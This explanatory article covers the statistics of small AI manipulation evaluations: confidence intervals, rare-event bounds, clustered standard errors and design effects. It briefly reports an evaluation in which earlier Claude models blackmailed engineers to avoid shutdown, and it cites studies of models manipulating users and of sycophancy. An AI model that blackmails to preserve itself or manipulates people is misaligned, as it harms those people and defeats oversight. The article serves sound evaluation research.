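# Statistical power and run-to-run variance in small evaluations of AI manipulation

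## What do manipulation evaluations measure, and why does a score carry error?

Manipulation evaluations test whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, influences people by getting around their judgement instead of informing it. Developers run these tests on their own models, and academic groups run them on models from various developers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence that a person can weigh and reject, while manipulation circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

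Readers of manipulation evaluations usually want to know whether this year's model manipulates more than last year's. These evaluations often use a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, or a few hundred people. With samples that small, chance alone can produce a gap between two models' scores or hide a real difference.

### Propensity tests and efficacy trials

Propensity is how often a model attempts manipulation or uses manipulative cues. Efficacy is how far it changes the beliefs or behaviour of real people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes efficacy as whether the AI succeeds in changing minds and propensity as how often it tries.

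A propensity test doesn't need a human audience. Researchers give the model a fixed set of items (each a prompt, question or scenario) and count the answers that contain manipulation. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 660 items in six categories. In the "sneaking" category, an item asks the model to summarise or rephrase a passage, and the answer counts against the model if it changes the passage's meaning. Each of 14 models answered every item once, and three LLM judges (language models that score another model's answers) assessed every answer. On average the judges found manipulation in 48% of answers, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date, but newer tests have a similar design. In *CogManip* (2026), 13 models went through 1,000 scenarios, and an AI judge scored the results on 15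 manipulative strategies, so each model gets a total per scenario instead of a yes or no.

An efficacy trial needs human participants. In a study from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 had one with a professional fundraiser, and 341 had a neutral conversation as a control. On average, people who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. Other trials measure different outcomes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who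 signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points.

Neither kind of test can replace the other. The donation trial measured persuasion in general, because the researchers had told the model to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is close to the rational end of the scale. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a changed belief may come partly from honest argument, not only from manipulative cues. Propensity tests measure attempts at manipulation, which may not influence anyone. When the DeepMind team measured both attempts and effects in the same project, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

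A propensity score also depends on the instructions the model was given. In the public policy conversations of the DeepMind study, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when its instructions told it to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. A statistical comparison of two models therefore requires giving both the same instructions.

### Why the sets are small

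Good test items take time to make. Kran and colleagues wrote their first examples by hand, had language models produce more in the same style, then reviewed the results and reworded some. The judge also needs checking. Akbulut and colleagues gathered 5,401 labels from crowd workers, and more from experts and their own researchers, to test an LLM judge on just 499 model replies.

An evaluation with many scenarios can have few distinct items. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models on 13,590 scenarios, which they produced by combining a modest set of material with five instruction framings and three incentive levels. In the debate task, every model argued over the same 23 claims. In the committee task, where a model with a secret affiliation rates candidates, each model's 180 scenarios came from just 12 slates.

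The cost of people's time limits human trials. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) were paid $2.50 for each text conversation, with a median length of a little over nine minutes. At that rate, a thousand conversations cost $2,500 in participant pay alone. Human persuaders, which some trials include for comparison, cost far more. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional fundraisers £140 an hour and employed 18 of them in the donation trial.

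### What a score estimates

Suppose a model manipulates on 20 of 100 items. The 20% score is exact for those 100 answers, but people almost always want to know how the model will behave in conversations with the public. The 100 items are a sample that stands in for those conversations.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats the items as random draws from a very large, unseen population of possible items, so the score becomes an estimate of the rate over that whole population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all the similar items that might have been in it. Generalized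 accuracy carries more uncertainty because it has to allow for the choice of items, so, as NIST's *New Report* points out, two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly over the wider population. Sometimes only the fixed set matters, as in the example *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives of a driving theory test whose questions are public, but this is rarely true of manipulation.

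Efficacy trials work the same way, but they sample people instead of items. The change in belief or behaviour measured among participants estimates the average change among everyone who might have taken part.

Treating the sample as a random draw is a simplification in both kinds of test. Researchers write the items rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were online survey takers who had chosen to take part, and that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently. The formulas below account only for random sampling error. If the pool itself is biased, a larger sample from it makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

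A manipulation score may not generalize far beyond the task that produced it. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by manipulation rate in each of five tasks and found almost no agreement between the rankings. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because each ranking had only six models and several tasks had only one or two repeats per condition. Even so, a model's score in a sales scenario is weak evidence of how much it would manipulate in a debate.

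The distance between a sample's score and the true value is the sampling error. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require knowing the true value. In a manipulation evaluation it has four main sources:

- Another 100 items, equally good, would have included more or fewer that tempt the model to manipulate.
- A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same item can produce a manipulative answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next.
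- The judge can score the same answer differently on a second reading, or if it is a different model or has differently worded instructions.
- In a human trial, another group of participants would have been easier or harder to sway.

Error from the judge is easy to overlook because it can leave the overall score almost unchanged. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 pick the better of two fixed answers to each of 500 general-purpose prompts, then repeated the exercise under the same conditions. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Using a different judge or different instructions can add another kind of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that the usual error estimates leave out these choices, and that the problem worsens with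 more data because the stated margin of error shrinks while the error from the judge does not.

The choice of items affects a model's score even if the model always gives the same answers. Wang imagines two such models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The number right would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a gap of 2 is no reason to prefer either model. Repeating the test on the same questions cannot reveal this variation.

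### Twenty against twenty-eight

If an older model manipulates on 20 of 100 items and a newer one on 28 of 100, a headline could truthfully report a 40% increase. Whether those scores show that the newer model is more manipulative depends on how far each might be from its true value.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value it estimates, due to chance. For items scored yes or no, Miller gives it as

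SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of items. (For graded scores like those in *CogManip*, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n does the same job.) The older model's standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points. The newer model's is √(0.28 × 0.72/100) = 0.045, or 4.5 points. With one answer per item, this figure already includes both the luck of which items came up and the luck of which answer the model gave.

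The gap between the models is 8 points, and it inherits error from both scores. For independent samples the two standard errors combine as squares:

SE of the difference = √(4.0² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.0 points

This is more than either error alone but less than their sum, because the two strokes of luck will sometimes cancel.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 8 ± 11.8, or about −4 to +20 points. The data are compatible with the newer model manipulating slightly less often than the old one, or twice as often. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small sets, though only slightly at 100 items with rates well away from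 0% and 100%.

A significance test of the same gap starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The 8-point gap is 1.33 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.18. If the models had the same true rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in roughly one in every five or six comparisons.

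Researchers conventionally declare a difference when p falls below 0.05. When the null hypothesis is true, this produces a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons, so more comparisons produce more false alarms. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether any individual human had out-persuaded the AI, using 318 separate estimates for 275 people. Three estimates came out above the AI at the 5% level. If everyone had exactly matched the AI, about 16 estimates would have crossed that threshold by luck, so the three may not reflect exceptional persuaders.

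P-values and confidence intervals are both easy to misread. A p-value of 0.18 does not mean there is an 18% chance that the two models are the same. The American Statistical Association's principles rule out that interpretation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *statistics organization speaks out on p values*. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with p-values and are less inclined to declare an effect present or absent, though many still overstate how certain it is that a given interval contains the true value.

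So the rise from 20 to 28 may be real, but these data do not establish it. They also do not establish that the models are alike, because the interval extends to +20, which would be a large increase. If the older model manipulated on 20 items, the newer one would need to manipulate on 33 of its 100 for the interval to exclude zero; 32 would fall just short. The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, which usually makes the interval too wide when both models answered the same items. With the same two rates on 400 items per model, the standard error of the difference would halve to 3 points, and the interval would run from about +2 to +14.

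## How precise is a score from a small set of items?

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is acceptably accurate when 20 of 100 answers are manipulative. It is much less accurate when the set is smaller or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Manipulation tests often have both problems, since their sets are small and some recent models score close to 0% on tests of attempted persuasion.

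Suppose a model gives manipulative answers to 2 of 50 items. The rate is 4%, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/50) = 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. A negative rate is impossible, but the upper end is more misleading because it looks plausible and is too low. A model with a true rate of 10%, which this interval excludes, would still produce two or fewer manipulative answers in about one in nine 50-item tests.

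The formula fails for two reasons. First, it relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of each draw. But with 50 items and a rate of 4%, the number of manipulative answers is usually between 0 and 5, and its distribution is lopsided. Second, the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so when a test happens to catch too little manipulation, the standard error is also too small.

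Statisticians call this the Wald interval and judge it by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true value. If the true rate is 2%, 36% of 50-item tests will contain no manipulative answers. The observed rate and standard error are then both zero, so the interval is a single point at zero and excludes the true rate. As a result, the "95%" interval covers the true rate only about 64% of the time. Coverage rises to about 87% with 100 items but falls to about 80% with 150, because the interval from a test with one manipulative answer now ends just below 2%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called this behaviour "chaotic" and warned that the textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe cannot be trusted.

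### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the bell curve but stops relying on the observed rate for the standard error. It goes through every possible true rate, works out the standard error that rate would produce, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the score. For 2 in 50, a true rate of 10% has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the observed 4% is only 1.4 standard errors away and 10% stays in. A true rate of 15% has a standard error of 5.0 points, which puts the observed score 2.2 away, and 15% drops out. Solving for the two ends gives

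(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of items and z is 1.96. For 2 in 50 the interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. It isn't centred on the observed 4%, and it can never extend below 0% or above 100%.

The exact interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, replaces the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when every item has the same chance of a manipulative answer. For 2 manipulative answers in 50, the interval runs from 0.5%, the rate at which 2 or more would have a probability of 2.5%, to 13.7%, the rate at which 2 or fewer would have that probability. Because the method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

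A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the data. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable. After s manipulative answers in n items, the beta-binomial model updates this prior to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, here 3 and 49. The middle 95% of this distribution, called a credible interval, runs from 1.2% to 13.5%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. Readers often wrongly interpret a confidence interval the same way.

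| Interval | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Coverage with 50 items and a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (±1.96 standard errors) | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% | 64% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% | 92% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 13.5% | 0.05% to 7.0% | 92% |

The Agresti-Coull interval is a shortcut for calculating by hand. It adds two manipulative and two harmless answers to the data, then applies the Wald formula. For 2 manipulative answers in 50, this gives 4 in 54 and an interval from 0.4% to 14.4%.

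Avoiding the Wald interval matters far more than which of these methods replaces it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares them over a range of sample sizes and rates. Coverage of the Wilson interval was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, but fell to 89% in the extreme case of 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Coverage of the exact interval was almost always above 95%. The paper prefers Agresti-Coull but calls all the alternatives to Wald reasonable. Brown and colleagues recommended Wilson or a Bayesian interval for small samples and Agresti-Coull for larger ones. All of these methods assume that the items are independent, so related items need a different treatment.

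### How far the usual interval falls short

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated these 80,000 simulations five times. For every set, they built an interval by each method, then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

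At 100 items, the 95% Wald interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller sets. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which concerns document search but uses the same formula, reports average coverage of 85.1% for 20 observations, falling close to zero when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also had too little coverage in the 2025 simulations. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their intended coverage even in the smallest sets.

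The paper calls the result "fairly catastrophic", which is strong wording for an average shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 items. But that average covers all true rates, including the middling ones where the Wald interval does well. Manipulation rates in a well-trained model are likely to be low, and the error is larger at low rates. For a 2% rate in 100 items, coverage is 87%.

The simulation also favours the Bayesian method because its true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with rates concentrated around particular values, including 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small sets, overstating the uncertainty, but this error shrank as the sets grew.

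They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score and Bayesian intervals for comparing two models, since the better non-Bayesian methods for a difference are harder to implement. The Bayesian comparison is easy to simulate by drawing many plausible rates for each model from its beta distribution, subtracting one model's rates from the other's, and taking the middle 95% of the differences. For the earlier comparison of 20 manipulative answers in 100 with 28 in 100, the interval is almost the same as the usual formula's −4 to +20 points. The simulation also gives a probability of about 90% that the newer model's true rate is higher. That probability depends on the uniform priors, which spread probability evenly over all pairs of rates and so give no probability to the two rates being exactly equal.

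The free Python libraries *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) and SciPy both compute Wilson and exact intervals. *evalci* computes them directly from a table of item scores, while SciPy is a general-purpose library.

### When the count is zero

If a model gives no manipulative answers on 50 items, the Wald interval for its manipulation rate runs from 0% to 0%, which implies no uncertainty. But a model that manipulates 5% of the time would also give no manipulative answers in about 8% of such tests.

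The largest true rate compatible with a clean result follows from a short calculation. If the rate is p and the items are independent, the probability of no manipulative answers in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for 50 items is 5.8%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one manipulative answer more than 95% of the time. This is a one-sided 95% bound, since there is no lower end to find. A two-sided interval puts only 2.5% in the upper tail, so it reaches about 7%.

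Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This approximation, called the "rule of three", gives an upper bound of 6% for 50 items, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no complications, but only for samples of more than 30. With 10 items the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

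The same equation gives the number of items needed to support a claim that manipulation is rare. If none of the answers is manipulative, it takes 59 items to support the claim that the rate is below 5%, 299 for below 1%, and 2,995 for below 0.1%. A set of 50 items is too small to support any of these claims. If the true rate were 5.8%, a million similar conversations would include 58,000 manipulative ones.

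Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* states that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score, meaning no blackmail, on the company's agentic misalignment evaluation. Earlier models sometimes blackmailed engineers in this test to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Chance cannot explain a fall from 96% to zero, so the newer models behave differently in that test. Anthropic also writes that the models "never engage in blackmail", but how well the results support "never" depends on the number of runs. After 100 runs without blackmail, the true rate could still be up to 3%, and after 1,000 it could be up to 0.3%. Those bounds apply only to situations like the ones in the test. The Jerusalem Post limited its account to behaviour "during testing", but ran it under the subheading "Ceased engaging in blackmail".

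When the older model's rate was already low, a fall to zero can easily be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the manipulative answers between two models at least as unevenly as observed. If the older model manipulated on 5 of 50 items and the newer one on none, the two-sided p-value is 0.056. The fall would have been significant at the conventional 0.05 level if the older model had manipulated on 6. Fisher's test is cautious in small samples, so 5 against 0 suggests a real fall, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour has gone.

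When a judge misses manipulation, the upper bound on the manipulation rate is too low. If an LLM judge catches only 80% of manipulative answers, zero detections in 50 items give an upper bound of about 7.5%, not 6%.

The rule of three gives a worst case, so it is poorly suited to ranking models. A model with no manipulative answers in 50 items has a bound of 6%, and one with none in 500 has a bound of 0.6%. The bounds differ only because the second test was larger, so they are not evidence that the second model manipulates less. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises such comparisons because they can be incoherent, and adds that the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined.

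Bayesian methods avoid treating the worst case as the estimate, but with no events in the data the result depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior, 0 in 50 gives a 95% upper bound of 5.7%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, the bound is just under 4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) concludes that analysts should put what they already know into the prior, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior for evaluations because they think an informative one may be arbitrary and bias the result. For a developer's claims about its own model, the uniform prior seems the safer default, since a reader who doubts the developer has no reason to accept its prior beliefs.

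### Reading error bars

Charts of evaluation results often show a bar around each score without explaining what the bar means. If it extends one standard error each way, it covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that people read such bars as near-certain limits and should roughly double them before comparing models. In an informal look at recent charts, he found that Google DeepMind gave standard errors, Scale AI gave an unlabelled plus-or-minus figure, and Anthropic named its resampling method but not the quantity plotted. The only report he found with 95% intervals as error bars came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

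Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals* recommends reporting standard errors and converting them to 95% intervals, but readers can mistake one for the other. A score of 28% ± 4.5 could mean a standard error of 4.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 37%, or it could mean a 95% interval of 23.5% to 32.5%.

Judging a difference between two scores by whether their error bars overlap causes errors in both directions. Suppose an older model manipulated on 20 of 100 items. The one-standard-error bars separate once a newer model reaches 29, although the p-value there is about 0.14. The 95% interval for the difference first excludes zero at 33, but the two models' own 95% intervals, which at that point are 12% to 28% for the older model and 24% to 42% for the newer one, overlap until the newer model reaches 38.

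Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is a stricter test than requiring a significant difference. The intervals separate when the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but a significant difference needs a gap of only 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always smaller. When the two standard errors are equal, intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence that two models differ, but overlapping intervals don't show whether they do. An interval for the difference itself is a direct test, but readers have to work it out themselves when developers publish only an error bar for each model.

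### How many papers report any uncertainty

Most benchmark papers up to 2024 reported no error bars. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and found that only 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. The review started from 46,114 articles, narrowed them by keyword and with an AI screening step, and divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers.

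Summaries often shorten this to 16% using statistical tests, as Arawjo does and as Bean and colleagues do later in their paper. Under the fuller wording, an error bar without a test would also count, so the share that ran a formal test may be lower. The figure is also approximate, because one main reviewer coded each paper, and when second reviewers coded a sample of 46, agreement across the categorical questions was moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The review covers benchmarks of all kinds and leaves out those that companies released without peer review, so it can't give a rate for manipulation tests or for developers' own safety reports.

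Every interval described here depends on the assumption that the items are random draws, but only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling to choose any of their items.

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the 16% figure shows that many papers lack the analysis needed for strong claims, but not that the reported differences are noise. Chandrahas took the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, and tested the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Five were significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The largest gap, 6.2 points, would be about one standard error of the difference on a test of 100 questions.

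## What changes when the items are related to one another?

The intervals described so far rely on independent items, meaning that knowing the model's answer to one item doesn't help predict its answer to another. Manipulation sets rarely meet this condition because researchers tend to build many items from a small amount of material, as Zaman and colleagues did with their 12 slates of candidates.

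A cluster is a group of items that resemble one another, such as paraphrases of one scenario or repeated answers to one item. Statements on one topic also form a cluster, since a model that misleads people about one vaccine may well do the same with the next. In conversation tests, all of the model's replies to a participant share that person, the subject and the earlier conversation. A judge that looks for several cues in each text also produces several related scores. *CogManip* covers 15 strategies, so its 15,000 scores per model come from only 1,000 scenarios.

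Related items repeat information. Suppose a researcher writes 20 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The set has 200 items, but the last nine versions of each scenario add no information. If the model manipulates on 30% of the items, the formula for independent items gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The correct standard error is 10.2 points, the same as for a 20-item test, so a confidence interval based on that formula is less than a third as wide as it should be.

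### The clustered standard error

Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. It adds a second term to the ordinary formula:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score across all items. The sum covers every pair of different items i and j that share a cluster, across all clusters, and counts each pair in both orders. Dividing by n² turns the variance of a total into the variance of an average.

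Each product is positive when two related items depart from the average in the same direction and negative when they depart in opposite directions. If 30% of answers are manipulative, a manipulative answer lies 0.7 above the average and a harmless one 0.3 below it. Two manipulative answers in a cluster contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = +0.49, two harmless ones +0.09, and one of each −0.21. If the answers in a cluster are unrelated, these contributions cancel out on average and the ordinary standard error is right. If they agree more often than they would by chance, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

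In the example, 6 scenarios produce manipulation in all ten versions and 14 in none. Each scenario has 90 ordered pairs of versions, so the sum is 6 × 90 × 0.49 + 14 × 90 × 0.09 = 378. Dividing by 200², adding the square of 3.2 points and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 10.2 points, the same as for 20 independent items.

The analyst has to decide what counts as a cluster. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, which in its example is a passage of text with several questions about it. In a manipulation set, this is usually the scenario or topic the items were written from. Because the formula covers every pair inside a cluster, clustering by scenario also accounts for smaller groupings within it, such as several replies in one conversation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing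 Persona Subspace*, a 2026 paper on models that pick up harmful behaviour from narrow training, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, which reduces 670 judged answers to 52 clusters in one of its measurements.

A bootstrap that resamples whole clusters instead of single items can give much the same result. A function in the *evalci* library by Chandrahas does this. *SyPS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), keeps all prompt variants of an item together when it resamples.

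### The design effect

Before running the test, researchers can use a simpler formula to see how much clustering matters. It uses the number of items in each cluster, m, and the intra-cluster correlation, r, which is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same cluster. Paraphrases of one scenario score no more alike than items from different scenarios when r = 0, and always score the same when r = 1.

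Each item has m − 1 partners in its cluster, and each partner adds r times the variance of a single score. The variance of the average therefore grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. It equals the number of items divided by the design effect. For 20 scenarios with 10 paraphrases each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 items are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. For a 30% manipulation rate, the interval widens from 24% to 36%, which assumes independent items, to 15% to 45%.

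A correlation of 0.5 is high. At a 30% overall rate, it means that manipulation rates vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, so some scenarios almost always draw out manipulation and many almost never do. With r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 200 items give as much information as about 105 independent items.

Adding more paraphrases soon stops improving precision much. With 50 paraphrases of each scenario instead of 10, the set grows to 1,000 items, but its effective size rises only from 36 to 39. The effective size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by r, here 20/0.5 = 40. A set of 100 scenarios with two paraphrases each has only 200 items but an effective size of 133. New scenarios therefore improve precision far more, though paraphrases can still show whether a result depends on wording.

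The formula assumes clusters of equal size. If sizes vary, using the average size underestimates the design effect, because the largest clusters inflate the variance most. The clustered standard error handles unequal clusters without any adjustment.

### How large the correction is in practice

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains school maths problems, each in ten languages.

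| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The last column is calculated from the design effect, which is the square of the ratio. It is approximate because the calculation treats the clusters in each test as equal in size. The threefold figure comes from questions that share a passage, although Chandrahas attributes it to repeated answers to the same question.

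These are reading and maths tests, so the ratios don't transfer directly to manipulation. Studies of related behaviours suggest that the correlation there can be substantial. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures whether models admit to being an AI when a user asks. It put 573 direct questions, written by people in five languages, to 17 text models in 24 scenarios. The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure, the scenario for 22% and the choice of model for 18%. These shares are on the statistical model's log-odds scale. The equivalent r for yes-or-no scores is usually lower, particularly for rare behaviours, so using 0.26 directly in the design effect would usually overstate it.

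*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models for sycophancy, meaning whether they would abandon a correct medical answer in favour of a user's false claim. Each model faced the same 500 questions in 48 conditions, which varied, for instance, whether the user claimed to be a doctor, giving 24,000 combinations per model. When the false claim came with the question, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average had 67 times the average question's odds of a sycophantic answer. A model one standard deviation above average had only 3.2 times the average model's odds, though this estimate is uncertain because it rests on five models. The large variation between questions leaves little doubt that reusing a question under many conditions repeats a great deal of information.

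A design effect for one model's score can be the wrong correction for a comparison between two models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 answers to each prompt. This gave a design effect of 5.90, which reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407. But every model received the same prompts, and if a prompt raises all the models' scores by the same amount, its effect cancels out of the difference between them. This design effect would therefore overstate the uncertainty of a comparison.

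When two models are compared, r is the correlation of their score differences within a cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates it for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, treating its 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions. The median r was only 0.001, but with clusters that large it still gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair, the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects, so the design effect was 31.5 and the roughly 12,000 questions were equivalent to about 380 independent ones. The same would happen in a manipulation set if a newer model were worse only in sales scenarios, for example.

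### When there are few clusters

With few clusters, the clustered standard error is unreliable and, on average, too small, however many items each cluster contains. A set with five topics, for example, provides only five observations of how much topics vary. The variation is also measured from the average of those same five topics, which makes them look less varied than they are.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where clusters are the same size and their average scores follow a bell curve.

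| Clusters | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval | Multiplier needed instead of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.01 |

A common rule of thumb is to have at least 30 to 50 clusters, though this isn't a sharp limit, and sets with very unequal clusters need more. Cluster resampling is also unreliable with few clusters. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, a 2026 benchmark paper on a different subject, resampled five datasets and obtained narrow intervals, but warns that they are not evidence of a large effective sample.

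The simplest remedy is a small-sample correction. The analyst multiplies the clustered variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with the multiplier from Student's t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom (last column of the table). With five clusters, these changes make the interval about 1.6 times as wide. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests whether language models share human illusions about time, built 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates. It clusters by template and applies a t-adjustment for illusions with fewer templates.

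The wild cluster bootstrap, a method from econometrics, avoids assuming a bell curve. To compare two models, the analyst calculates the score difference on each item, then assumes the true difference is zero. Under that assumption, a cluster's differences could as easily have had the opposite signs, so a computer flips the signs of whole clusters at random and recalculates the average difference divided by its clustered standard error. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of results at least as extreme as the real one. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives an equally extreme result, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. With five clusters, then, no difference between the models, however large, could be significant at the 0.05 level.

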